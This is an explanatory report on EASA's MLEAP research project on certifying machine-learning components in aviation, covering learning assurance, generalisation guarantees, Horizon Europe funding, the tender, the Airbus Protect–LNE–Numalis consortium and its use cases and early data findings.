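# The EASA Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project: origins, funding, consortium and timeline

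## What did EASA want from MLEAP, and why?

Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) was a research project on how to certify aviation systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of rules a programmer wrote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts EU aviation safety rules, commissioned it with money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Airbus Protect, a subsidiary of Airbus, led the work with the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The contract ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024.

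Before EASA signed the MLEAP contract, it had published a list of what an applicant should demonstrate about a machine-learning component. For several items, nobody had a practical way to do this at the scale industry had in mind, and EASA wanted MLEAP to find practical methods.

### The normal route to approval

Aviation authorities approve conventional software based on how its developers built it, an approach the industry calls development assurance. Engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware, which breaks at random, but they do not quantify the reliability of software, as EASA explains in *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that MLEAP set out to support. The worse the consequences of a software failure, the stricter the assurance level, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

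Engineers draw the process as a V. Down the left side, they break aircraft requirements into system requirements, then software item requirements, and finally code. Each requirement traces to the one above it. Up the right side, they test the code, items and systems against those requirements and confirm that the tests cover every requirement. Two standards govern most of this process, ED-79A/ARP4754A for aircraft and systems and ED-12C/DO-178C for software. An assessor can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves and a requirement to the test that checks it.

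A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image breaks that chain. Engineers can still write the top-level requirement ("locate the runway to this accuracy in these conditions") and write and check the code that runs the network. But the network's behaviour also depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by a training algorithm, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. In its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0, EASA (2020) attributed the behaviour of such a component to its training data and learning process, which makes the result harder to trace to higher-level requirements. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but its output for a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data, and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the output. Ordinary code coverage is little help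 because a few images will exercise nearly every line of a network's code while revealing almost nothing about how it will handle the next image.

### From the roadmap to the first concept paper

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its AI roadmap in February 2020. By then it had received the first applications for projects with limited use of machine learning, and manufacturers expected the first certified pilot assistance in 2025 and full autonomy around 2035. The roadmap introduced "learning assurance", the part of EASA's guidance that adapts development assurance to components trained from data. In 2020 this was mostly a list of headings: data quality, independence of test data, choice of model, and verification. EASA also undertook to map existing research projects, identify the gaps, and "promote or launch the missing ones". MLEAP was one of the projects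 it launched.

Much of the content for those headings came from two studies EASA conducted with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing autopilot software, called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. It produced the W-shaped process, EASA's sequence of development and verification steps for a machine-learning component. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft by camera. Its 2021 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, reissued with an added appendix (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covers moving a trained model onto aircraft hardware, explainability, and safety assessment of the complete system.

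In their joint press release, which appeared as AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the partners wrote that CoDANN II "answers the remaining questions" left by the first study. Daedalean was developing products that would need this kind of approval, so some optimism is unsurprising. The report is more careful. It investigates every step of the W-shaped process but also lists points for future research.

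EASA used both studies in its first concept paper, which it dates to April 2021 in a flyer, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, and to December 2021 on its project page. The April text was a consultation draft, which Aviation Today (2021) covered while it was open for comment until 30 June. When EASA released the final version, Issue 01, in December, it mentioned the ten weeks of public consultation from April to June as one of several rounds. The flyer links to the announcement of this final version, so December 2021 is the better date for the document behind MLEAP.

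Issue 01 is not binding, and EASA described it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. It consists of numbered objectives, some with an "anticipated" means of compliance, meaning a method an applicant can use to show the regulator that it meets a requirement. It covers only applications that assist a human, use supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and have models that stop learning before approval.

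### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance, as EASA defines it, should give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the system meets its requirements with sufficient guarantees of generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is a trained model's ability to keep its performance on data it has not seen. Robustness concerns its behaviour under adverse inputs, such as sensor noise or unusual weather. The W-shaped process spreads the work over nine steps:

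1. **Requirements.** The applicant defines the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the component should work, and writes its safety, performance and other requirements. Conventional methods largely suffice.
2. **Data management.** Developers collect, label and clean the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets. They check completeness (the data cover the whole ODD) and representativeness (their distribution resembles that of real inputs).
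3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm, the error measures and the training hardware, and record what performance they expect.
4. **Training.** The algorithm adjusts the weights. Developers compare candidate models on the validation set and repeat until one performs well enough.
5. **Learning process verification.** Developers measure the chosen model on the test set, which played no part in training. If a poor result sends them back to change the data or the settings, they may need a fresh test set, because the old one has now influenced the design.
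6. **Implementation.** Developers convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware and check the effect of every conversion.
7. **Inference model verification.** They test the converted model again, this time also for execution time and memory use.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A separate check confirms that the data sets were the right ones, that they cover the ODD, and that the promised guarantees hold.
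9. **Requirements verification.** The applicant tests the component inside the full system against the requirements from step 1, again with conventional methods.

The process is W-shaped because it goes down and up twice, first to train and check a model in the laboratory, then to install and check it on the target hardware. Conventional development assurance continues in parallel for every part of the system that does not use machine learning.

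### What the levels mean

EASA also classifies applications by how much the machine does and how much control the human keeps. The concept paper sets out five classes in three levels:

| Level | What the system does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Predicts a trajectory for a controller |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
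| 2 | Decides or acts automatically; a person oversees every decision and can overrule it | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot decides to go around |
| 3A | Decides or acts automatically; a person can step in when safety requires it | Flies one drone of a fleet, whose operator can end the flight after an alert |
| 3B | Decides or acts with no possibility of human override | Fully autonomous operation |

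Level 1 is assistance to a human, Level 2 is collaboration (EASA later spoke of human-AI teaming), and Level 3 is advanced automation. Level 1B matters most for MLEAP. A system is Level 1B if it supports a decision that the human alone makes, even if it offers only two options or only some of the possible ones. It moves to Level 2 once it carries out an action itself, for instance by contacting air traffic control after the pilot has approved the frequency.

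The AI level is separate from the assurance level. A Level 1 tool can be safety-critical if a pilot relies on bad advice at the wrong moment.

### An objective without an agreed method

Objective LM-04 is one sentence long: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees." Developers can measure a model's error on the data they hold, which EASA calls the in-sample error, E_in. What matters for safety is the error to expect in operation, E_out. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

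G = |E_out − E_in|

No finite data set can fix this gap with certainty, so a guarantee has to be a statement of probability:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A generalisation bound is a mathematical upper limit on the gap. The concept paper includes a classic one:

G < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

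In this formula, n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a family of models by the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with more complexity.

For example, if a model from a family with a VC dimension of one million is trained on one million examples, the bound is about 0.83, using natural logarithms. This guarantees only that the error rate in flight will be within 83 percentage points of the rate in training, which is worthless. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take around 124 billion examples. EASA knew of this problem from the first CoDANN study and conceded that, for large models such as neural networks, the values are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It hoped for sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

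EASA did offer a fallback, which was to derive the guarantee from a large separate test set so that it no longer depends on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result, about 26,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Making the estimate a hundred times more precise takes ten thousand times as many examples, or about 265 million. The fallback may well be enough for a modest advisory tool, but it soon becomes impractical for a function whose failure could endanger an aircraft. In every case, it works only if the test examples resemble what the system will encounter in service.

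This weakness also affects the safety assessment. Conventional software needs no failure rate, but EASA suggested that applicants might estimate one for a learned component from its operational error. They would infer that error from the measured error and the gap, so the failure rate is useless if the bound on the gap is. Even a good estimate is an average, so it can hide a small set of conditions in which the model fails often. EASA acknowledged that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis remained difficult.

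The objectives on data and robustness had similar gaps. To check that the data was complete, EASA proposed dividing the ODD into cells, one for each combination of operating conditions, and counting the data points in each. Ten conditions with ten ranges each would produce ten billion cells, and EASA warned that the approach might not scale. For robustness, it considered formal methods, which prove properties of a model mathematically, but noted that in current research they seemed limited to local evaluations, which can cover the inputs near a given one without covering the rest of the ODD.

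### The aims as EASA wrote them

On its project page, EASA gave MLEAP a short-term aim and a medium-term one. The short-term aim was to simplify certification and approval by finding "concrete means of compliance" for the learning assurance objectives at all three levels, "with a specific focus on Level 1B and Level 2". Issue 01 did not cover Level 2, so part of the work would precede the guidance it was meant to support. But the focus matches the industry timetable in the roadmap, which put crew assistance in 2022–2025 and human-machine collaboration in 2025–2030.

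The medium-term aim was to ease "some remaining limitations" on accepting machine learning where safety depends on it. EASA did not list those limitations there, but the concept paper includes an obvious candidate. For airborne equipment, EASA expected to restrict machine learning in items at assurance levels A and B, the two highest, and it set similar limits for air traffic management. It also ruled out the common practice of assigning a component a lower assurance level because another part of the system backs it up. EASA promised to revisit the restriction once it had more experience. Evidence from MLEAP could help with that, but the aim does not commit EASA to easing any particular limitation.

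As output, EASA requested reports identifying methods and tools for three kinds of guarantee:

- that data sets are complete and representative;
- that a model's performance generalises to unseen data;
- that algorithms and models are robust.

The three depend on one another, since a generalisation figure means little if the test data miss part of the ODD. EASA also wanted three aviation use cases to try the methods on, in a software and hardware environment that its staff could access remotely or receive as packages. It wanted the main documents and data from each step of the W-shaped process as well. Its experts could then inspect a worked example as they would an applicant's file.

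The contract required the consortium to identify and test ways of obtaining guarantees, not to deliver the guarantees themselves. The consortium could fully meet that requirement even if every method turned out to have serious limits. *MLEAP Final Report* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues) describes the task as recommending methods and tools. EASA would still decide which of them an applicant could rely on.

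## How was the project funded, and how was the contract awarded?

EASA had no budget of its own for this research, and its annual contribution from the EU did not cover such projects, so the money had to come from Horizon Europe. In June 2021, the European Commission set aside funds for aviation safety research in its Horizon Europe work programme. In February 2022, it signed an agreement to give those funds to EASA. EASA then bought the research from the Airbus Protect consortium, which had won a public tender. EASA had collected the bids before the funding agreement was in place.

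### How the money reached EASA

The Commission adopted the work programme for 2021 and 2022 on 15 June 2021, as Decision C(2021)4200. In Cluster 5, the part of Horizon Europe that covers climate, energy and mobility, it included six research actions for EASA to manage. The terms are in the European Commission's *European Union Contribution Agreement with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency* (2022). A contribution agreement is the contract by which the Commission gives EASA research money and the task of spending it. This one provided up to €14.2 million, divided as follows:

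| Action | Subject | Budget (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lessons from recent accidents and incidents | 3.4 |
| 2 | Safety standards for new concepts and technologies | 3.4 |
| 3 | Runway safety | 2.1 |
| 4 | Standards for the digital transformation of aviation | 2.1 |
| 5 | Health standards for flight crews | 1.7 |
| 6 | Effects of security measures on safety | 1.5 |

MLEAP was item A2.3, one of five projects that shared the €3.4 million for Action 2. The other four covered flying with a reduced crew or a single pilot, risk assessment tools for novel technologies, devices that make light aircraft visible to one another, and standards for drones. The agreement does not list a separate amount for MLEAP.

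The Commission and EASA agreed that Action 2 would build on earlier research and prepare changes to safety standards, without developing new technology. They listed certification standards for AI in safety-critical aviation applications among the possible results. This went beyond the methods and tools that EASA later requested from MLEAP.

The EU calls this arrangement indirect management. The Commission can run a research programme directly, often through one of its executive agencies, or it can entrust both the task and the money to another body. Under Article 86 of its founding regulation, Regulation 2018/1139, EASA carries out the civil aviation parts of the EU research programme whenever the Commission has delegated the necessary powers to it. According to EASA's *Research & Innovation*, the agency proposes to manage projects that meet the needs of aviation authorities, and suggests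 more general aviation topics for funds run by bodies such as the European Climate, Infrastructure and Environment Executive Agency.

The Commission agreed to pay EASA the full €14.2 million in one instalment, within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement, and gave it seven years to complete the work. EASA would apply its own accounting, audit and procurement rules. In return, it took full financial responsibility for the money, including any it wrongly paid to contractors, and agreed to report on its progress every year. The Commission could reduce its contribution if EASA did the work late, only in part, or not in line with the agreement.

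EASA also received a 7% fee, which the agreement defines in two ways. The main text, which prevails in a conflict, sets it at 7% of the eligible direct costs, while the budget annex sets it at 7% of the maximum contribution, or €994,000. Since the fee comes out of the €14.2 million, EASA could spend at most about €13.27 million on direct costs (14.2 divided by 1.07) and keep about €929,000. The six budgets in the table add up to exactly €14.2 million, which leaves no room for the fee, so the amount available for contracts must have been a little lower than the table shows.

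The Commission's director-general for transport signed the agreement on 23 February 2022. It took effect once both parties had signed, and the European Commission's *Amendment No. 1 to Contribution Agreement MOVE/B3/SUB/2022-l 83/SI2.867424* gives 25 February as its date of conclusion. The amendment later raised the ceiling to €22.7 million to pay for seven further research topics. None of the extra money was for MLEAP, so €14.2 million is still the right figure to compare MLEAP with.

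### A purchase instead of a grant

Most consortia in Horizon Europe receive grants. The funder publishes a broad topic, and groups of companies and universities propose their own projects. The funder picks the best proposals and usually reimburses the participants' eligible costs. The contribution agreement defines a grant as a direct financial contribution "by way of donation" towards somebody else's activities.

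Under the budget annex, EASA had to spend the money through procurement procedures, so it bought MLEAP as a service. In a procurement, the buyer specifies what it needs, bidders offer to supply it at a price, and the winner must deliver the agreed services.

This gave EASA much more control over the content. It could set the topics, the use cases and its own access to the working files to suit its concept paper. A consortium applying for a grant might have chosen problems that were more interesting to researchers, or closer to its members' products, but less useful to a regulator. The disadvantage was that bidders could compete on how to answer EASA's questions but had little scope to propose different ones.

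EASA had to ensure that the Commission could use the results, including the reports, free of charge, and that its contractors granted the Commission the same right. The Commission did not acquire ownership of the results.

### The tender

EASA was advertising the project by 26 July 2021, when the aviation software company Inxelo Technologies posted a copy of the advance notice, titled *Machine Learning Application Approval*. The copy gives a budget of €1.5 million from Horizon Europe, whose work programme the Commission had adopted six weeks earlier. It also gives the tender reference as EASA.2020.HVP.18, but the year appears to be a mistake, since EASA lists the tender as EASA.2021.HVP.18.

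Bids were due by 4 November 2021, according to EASA's list, almost four months before the contribution agreement took effect on 25 February 2022. Eight other Horizon Europe tenders in the list also closed before the agreement took effect, though MLEAP's closed first. The Commission evidently knew about the overlap, since the agreement's work plan has Action 2 starting in the third quarter of 2021.

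EASA took little financial risk by inviting bids before the agreement was in place. EU procurement rules let a public buyer cancel a tender at any time before it signs the contract, so EASA could have dropped the project if the agreement had fallen through. The bidders would have borne the cost of preparing their offers. Inviting bids early also saved time, because EASA could hardly have started the project in May 2022 if it had waited for the agreement.

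Bids closed a month before EASA released the final version of its first concept paper, so bidders had to base their plans on the consultation draft.

Most of what is public about the award comes from a request made on the website AsktheEU under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. In *EASA.2021.HVP.18 tender contract*, Schlapbach (2022) asked whether EASA had awarded the contract, to whom and for how much, and requested the award letter, the evaluation, the contract and the winning bid. According to Schlapbach, EASA had planned to choose a winner in January 2022 and sign the contract in February.

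EASA missed those dates. In its first reply to Schlapbach, in a file dated 8 April 2022, it said it could release parts of the evaluation report and the contract "after the signature of the contract with the successful tenderer". This suggests that EASA had chosen a winner but not yet signed. The contract period began on 3 May, about three months later than planned. EASA had no contribution agreement to fund the contract until 25 February, which can explain some of the delay but not the nine weeks that followed.

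After EASA announced the project, Schlapbach wrote again to ask for the signed contract and the evaluation reports "for all 7 tenderers", a number that presumably came from EASA's first reply. EASA answered on 24 May with a letter and a redacted evaluation report, but did not attach the contract or the winning bid. The website lists the request as "partially successful".

Seven bids is a respectable number for a specialised project of this size. EASA had to relaunch another tender in the programme, on a dangerous loss of lift that can affect helicopters in descent.

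### The contract and its value

The two-year contract was worth €1,457,400, according to EASA. This was €42,600 (about 3%) less than the advertised budget. Competition between seven bidders does not seem to have lowered the price much, which is common when the buyer publishes its budget in advance.

MLEAP took up about 43% of the budget for Action 2 and about 10% of the whole agreement. The agreement did not require EASA to give one of five projects such a large share. Another of the five, on drone standards, received €314,000. The two contracts left about €1.6 million for the other three projects, before any allowance for EASA's fee.

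Still, the budget was small for the task. It came to about €61,000 a month for three organisations, to cover three technical topics, three use cases, public events and project management. EASA staff also supervised the research, because the Commission had delegated the project's contractual and technical management to the agency, as EASA noted when it published the final report.

Press coverage of the award contains two errors. The French trade site ActuIA put the funding at €1,475,400, but EASA's figure is €1,457,400. Two digits are swapped, so this is almost certainly a typing mistake.

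The other error concerns the timing. EASA announced that it had signed contracts for MLEAP and four other projects after calls for tender, but Alcock (2022) reported in the aviation trade press on 2 June that the EU had launched a tender for them that week. Bidding had closed seven months earlier, and the same article names MLEAP's appointed leader as the Airbus business Apsys, which later became part of Airbus Protect. The five were the first of 15 planned tenders under the agreement, and EASA intended to award the rest by the end of 2022.

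### How the Commission would judge success

In the agreement, the European Commission and EASA set two measures of success for projects like MLEAP.

- **Delivery:** by the end of the project, the contractor should have achieved 90% of the objectives and deliverables in the technical specifications.
- **Impact:** within a year of the end, the European Plan for Aviation Safety should include a rulemaking task, safety promotion or new research in response to the project. This plan is EASA's published programme of future safety work. For MLEAP, the deadline was early May 2025.

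Neither measure is demanding. The agreement has no method for calculating the 90%, and EASA itself wrote the specifications, supervised the work and reported on it to the Commission. The MLEAP contract also did not require the methods to succeed, so the consortium could reach the target without giving applicants a way to comply.

The impact measure concerns what EASA does with the reports. It requires EASA only to plan an activity, not to complete one or adopt a rule. New research counts as an activity, so a project could meet the target by leading to another project. The planned activity should also "adequately address the threat", wording that suits research on cabin fires or helicopter accidents better than research on how to approve a new technology.

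The two sides also set broader goals for the agreement as a whole. EASA should use the results in new safety risk assessments, plan a rule change where the research supported one, and share the findings within the EU and with regulators elsewhere. No payment depended on meeting these goals. The standard conditions allow the Commission to pay by results, but the budget annex doesn't link any amount to a result, and EASA was to receive all the money at the start.

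The two sides wrote more detailed measures for the seven topics added in the European Commission's amendment. They raised the target for meeting project objectives to 100% and set new targets for improving authority staff's knowledge and EASA's internal processes. The rulemaking target was 80%, "depending on priorities and resources availability". MLEAP stayed under the original measures, which do not count what EASA's experts learned from the project.

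## Who carried out the work, and how was it divided?

Each of the three consortium members took one of EASA's technical questions. LNE worked on data, Airbus Protect on generalisation and Numalis on robustness. Airbus Protect also held the contract and managed the project, while LNE supplied the technical lead. EASA was the client, but it assigned one of its own specialists to each technical task.

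### The three members

EASA awarded the contract to APSYS, an Airbus subsidiary specialising in safety and industrial risk. ActuIA reported that in July 2022, two months after work began, Airbus decided to merge APSYS with the services side of Airbus Cybersecurity to form Airbus Protect. Airbus Protect sells consulting, software and training, and its consultants help customers comply with regulations and obtain certification. The company had also worked on AI in French research projects, including DEEL, which studied machine learning in critical systems, and PRISSMA, which was carried out for the transport ministry. Michel Kaczmarek managed MLEAP for the company, and Thiziri Belkacem and Jean-Baptiste Rouffet presented its technical work.

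LNE, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, is a public body under the French economy ministry. It dates from 1901 and does testing, certification and metrology for every branch of industry. According to its profile in EASA's slides *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), it had evaluated more than 950 AI and robotic systems since 2008. In July 2021 it introduced a certification scheme for AI development processes, which it describes as the first of its kind. LNE's Olivier Galibert was technical lead for the whole project. EASA's project page lists him under Airbus Protect but gives an LNE email address.

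Numalis is a small company in Montpellier, with 20 staff in May 2023 and 23 by July 2024. It specialises in formal methods for AI and sells software that measures a model's robustness and helps explain its behaviour. Its markets include aeronautics, defence, space, rail and health. It also edits an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness, so it knew the international standards that EASA's guidance would have to fit. Arnault Ioualalen led its team, according to *MLEAP project*, the company's announcement of the final report.

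All three belonged to Confiance.ai, a programme in which some 50 French companies and research bodies work on trustworthy AI (LNE, *Rapport d'activité 2022*). Even so, the consortium did not meet in person until its first public event, in Cologne in November 2022 (Rochambeau, 2022, *MLEAP Stakeholders Day 2022*), when a quarter of the contract period had passed.

### EASA as client

Willy Sigl managed the project for EASA, and Xavier Henriquel was its technical lead. Henriquel also followed the work on generalisation, François Triboulet followed data, and Guillaume Soudain, who ran EASA's AI programme, followed robustness. Henriquel told LNE in an interview for its annual report that the consortium met regularly on each topic and presented deliverables every six months.

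EASA supervised the work more closely than a client would just to check that a contractor delivers on time. It discussed and agreed the detailed goals of each task with the consortium, and people on both sides sometimes described the agency as a partner. Henriquel and Numalis both listed EASA as a member of the consortium, but legally it was not one. EASA's project sheet lists Airbus Protect as contractor and LNE and Numalis as consortium members, and EASA owns the copyright in the reports.

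### The five tasks

EASA divided the project into three technical tasks and two supporting ones. In the final report, the consortium names the member in charge of each technical task and the objectives it addressed:

| Task | Consortium lead | EASA lead | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data completeness and representativeness | LNE | François Triboulet | DA-03, DA-04, DM-07 |
| 2. Generalisation | Airbus Protect | Xavier Henriquel | LM-03, LM-04, LM-07, LM-09, LM-10, LM-14 |
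| 3. Robustness and stability | Numalis | Guillaume Soudain | LM-02, LM-11, LM-12, LM-13 |

Task 4 covered communication, knowledge-sharing and stakeholder relations, and Task 5 covered project management. Airbus Protect supplied the project manager and hosted one of the public events, but EASA and the other members also helped present the work.

The objectives for Task 1 require an applicant to define the parameters of the operational design domain (DA-03) and to document the data requirements (DA-04). These requirements cover the data's origin, labelling, accuracy and completeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets from one another. The applicant must then check the data against them throughout the data management process (DM-07). LNE's job was to find methods for doing this and to identify which kinds of data each method suited.

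Task 2 included LM-04, which requires quantifiable generalisation guarantees. Under LM-14, the applicant must check the promised bound against the test set. LM-09 and LM-10 require the applicant to test the trained model's performance and check its behaviour against the requirements. LM-07 concerns the choice of model, since a very simple one may miss real patterns in the data and a very flexible one may learn accidental ones. LM-07 also requires evidence that the training can be reproduced. LM-03 covers the software and hardware used for training.

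In Task 3, LM-02 requires the applicant to set acceptable levels of robustness and stability, and the other three objectives require checks. LM-11 covers the learning algorithm, which should not produce a very different model if developers remove a few training examples and train again. LM-12 covers the trained model, whose output should not change much when a normal input changes slightly, and LM-13 covers the same model's robustness in adverse conditions. Numalis also had to reconcile EASA's vocabulary with that of ISO/IEC, which tends to treat stability and robustness as one property.

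Airbus Protect's guarantees relied on the kind of data checks that LNE was studying. Most generalisation bounds assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. The consortium acknowledged that this often cannot be verified in practice. Numalis's tests could also reveal errors in the data. When Numalis examined a heartbeat classifier, several of the examples with unstable results turned out to be mislabelled.

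The consortium did not plan to install any model on aircraft hardware, which left one part of the W-shaped process largely out of scope. It could only partly address IMP-06, the evaluation of the converted model. An applicant would still need its own method of showing that a model behaves the same in the aircraft as in the laboratory.

The objective numbers come from Issue 2 of the concept paper, which EASA published in March 2024, two months before the contract ended. Several of the means of compliance that EASA anticipated there relied on MLEAP's results, so the consortium was partly working towards objectives that its own findings had informed.

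### The aviation use cases

In all three technical tasks, the researchers surveyed published methods, selected the promising ones and tried them on small, mostly public data sets, such as pictures of clothing, before moving on to aviation. Some of these data sets came from the members' earlier work, including LNE's photographs of plants. Familiar data made it easier to tell whether a strange result came from the method or the data.

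The number of aviation use cases seems to have grown. In Airbus Protect's *European Union's Horizon Europe research and innovation program* (2022), a web page from the first months of the project, the company promised "at least one real-scale aviation use case". The consortium eventually used three, which it chose to cover different domains, types of data and levels of complexity, but it did not intend to certify any of them.

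| Use case | Data | From Airbus | From public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech-to-text | Sound recordings and transcripts | About 150 hours of speech; speech models | Four speech collections; open-source models |
| Visual inspection for aircraft damage | Photographs | Images of dents and lightning strikes; models in development | The underlying image-recognition model |
| ACAS Xu drone collision avoidance | Tables of numbers | None listed | Standard tables; published neural networks |

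The first use case turns spoken exchanges between controllers and pilots into text. This is a demanding test because controllers speak quickly, in many accents, over noisy radio channels, and an error in a call sign or an instruction can be dangerous. The recordings and models came from BoostHLT, an Airbus speech recognition project. Airbus provided about 100 hours of French-accented English and 50 hours of Chinese-accented English, all from normal operations with no emergencies. The consortium added four public collections, about 34 hours by its figures, and compared Airbus's models with open-source ones.

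The second detects dents and lightning damage in photographs of an aircraft's surface, so that inspectors can finish sooner. It also came from an internal Airbus project, which was still comparing models and had no final version. The training data included 3,659 images for dents but only 28 for lightning strikes, although those 28 contained 440 separate strikes. The system was supposed to work both indoors and outdoors, but the images weren't labelled as indoor or outdoor, so it was hard to check whether the data covered both. Task 1 was meant to answer this kind of question.

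ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones that tells the drone to carry on or to turn gently or sharply to either side. The standard version looks up the instruction in tables with about 600 million entries, which take up 2 gigabytes, a lot for a small aircraft. 45 small neural networks would replace the tables, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The tables come from RTCA, the American aviation standards body. The consortium also drew on models and data from DEEL and from a working group of EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart.

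For ACAS Xu, the researchers knew the whole operational design domain in advance and could compare a network's output with the correct one at every point in the tables. This was useful for checking the methods, but ACAS Xu was an odd test of generalisation because the network only has to reproduce a known table. The consortium recognised that the example risked oversimplifying the problem.

### The shared server

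The consortium members ran the aviation use cases on one dedicated server hosted by Airbus Protect. It had 384 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card with 16 gigabytes of video memory. Users accessed the experiments through a secured portal and worked in protected folders, according to EASA's slides from the closing event, *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024). Numalis installed its commercial analysis tool, Saimple, on the same server.

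The hardware affected at least one experiment. Numalis found that analysing the damage-detection model took a lot of computation, so it replaced one of the model's mathematical functions with a simpler one and retrained the model for four days. The new version was quicker to analyse but much worse at finding dents that are visible only under a lamp, with an average precision of about 15%, compared with 67% for the original. Some of the robustness results therefore apply to this less accurate version, which Airbus would have had little reason to use.

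EASA arranged access to the detailed models and data sets, but outsiders did not get this access. The Airbus recordings and photographs could not be shared with third parties, and the consortium put proprietary information in an appendix that it removed from the public version of the final report. It also redrew a diagram of the speech system to protect Airbus's intellectual property.

### Commercial interests and safeguards

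An Airbus company led MLEAP, and EASA expects the project's findings to support RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on AI. EASA certifies Airbus aircraft, so the research would inform the rules for Airbus products. The company also led the task on generalisation, where it assessed models from its own group, and it sells certification advice to other firms.

Numalis had a more specific interest, since it would benefit if EASA accepted formal methods as a means of compliance. It used Saimple in several of the robustness tests, including those on the damage-detection model. Most of the available tools were academic, and only a few commercial products were beginning to appear. Numalis was also helping align EASA's terms with ISO/IEC standards in a field where it was a standards editor.

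The arrangement had practical reasons. Aircraft manufacturers have recordings, images and unfinished models that a regulator or university would struggle to obtain, and few companies can apply formal methods to large neural networks. A consortium with no stake in the outcome would probably have had to rely on public examples.

The consortium states in the final report that the use cases involve no conflict of interest, because none of its companies had submitted them to EASA for approval before the project. This rules out the most direct conflict, in which an applicant uses a research contract to advance a pending application. It does not rule out a conflict over later applications, or remove a manufacturer's general interest in rules it can easily meet.

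Henriquel, the client's technical lead, called LNE a guarantee of the project's neutrality, but he said so in LNE's own annual report, so the praise is not independent. Still, LNE is a public body that doesn't build aircraft, and its own technical lead had a say in all three tasks. LNE's neutrality has limits, though, because it sells AI evaluation and certification and could gain work from stricter data requirements.

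Publication was a stronger safeguard. Other researchers can repeat much of the work on ACAS Xu and on the public speech recordings, but not the tests on Airbus's photographs. The members also published unfavourable results. Airbus's damage-detection models missed their accuracy target, and Numalis reported that Saimple took 15 to 75 minutes to analyse one image with a fairly small detection model and could produce result files of several hundred gigabytes.

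The reports have no legal force. Belkacem and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the views are their own and that nothing in the document binds EASA. An applicant can't cite an MLEAP recommendation as an approved method unless EASA adopts it. However, EASA had already used the project's first findings in Issue 2 of its concept paper.

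## When were the results delivered, and did they meet the aims?

The consortium delivered its reports close to schedule and covered all three topics EASA had asked about. It found workable methods for checking robustness, partial ones for checking data, and no satisfactory way to guarantee how well deep neural networks generalise. EASA has since used the results in its guidance, but two of the documents meant to build on them have run late.

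### The schedule

Most of these dates come from EASA's project page:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Contract period begins |
| 24 November 2022 | First stakeholder day, in Cologne and online, with about 60 participants |
| 11 May 2023 | Interim report, 258 pages |
| 17 May 2023 | Second stakeholder day, at EASA's AI Days in Cologne |
| 21 June 2023 | Two sessions at the Paris Air Show |
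| 30 June 2023 | Presentation to the joint EUROCAE and SAE working group on AI standards |
| 25 January 2024 | Third stakeholder day, at Airbus in Toulouse |
| 2 May 2024 | Contract period ends |
| 28 May 2024 | Date on the final report and its executive summary |
| 3 July 2024 | Closing event, at EASA's AI Days in Cologne |

In the slides from the closing event (EASA, 2024), the consortium divides its work into four phases: the survey of published methods, two rounds of tests on simple data sets, and the aviation use cases.

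The interim report came halfway through the contract and consisted mainly of the survey, a shortlist of methods and a description of the use cases. It also included a first version of a development pipeline. The consortium had not yet evaluated the shortlisted methods on the aviation use cases and had less than a year left to do it.

### Data: many methods, none sufficient alone

LNE reviewed more than 80 methods for assessing data sets and selected about 20 for testing. It dismissed few of them, but none was good enough to use alone. According to *MLEAP*, the final report's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, the underlying reason is that developers rarely know the full extent and distribution of the real conditions, which they would need to know to measure completeness or representativeness objectively. Almost no tools measure these properties directly, so LNE had to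 infer them from related quantities, such as how varied the images are or how many near-duplicates a data set contains.

LNE's tests on the damage-detection photographs show why one method of assessing a data set is not enough. The developers had enlarged this data set with altered copies of existing images, a technique called data augmentation. LNE first used principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers so that the whole set can be plotted on a chart. With augmentation, the points became denser, which LNE read as better completeness, but they covered a smaller area, which it read as worse representativeness. LNE then recorded which parts of the network responded to the images. The patterns were the same with and without augmentation, so LNE concluded that the model had learned nothing from the extra images. A developer who used only the first method might have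 thought the larger data set was an improvement.

LNE also tried Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding faulty data. Among the 3,659 training images for dents, it flagged 284 as blurry, 231 as oddly sized and 143 as near-duplicates, which gives a human reviewer a useful place to start. But LNE found that Cleanlab's assessments depend heavily on the model used with it, and recommended the tool only for classification, where a model assigns each input to a category.

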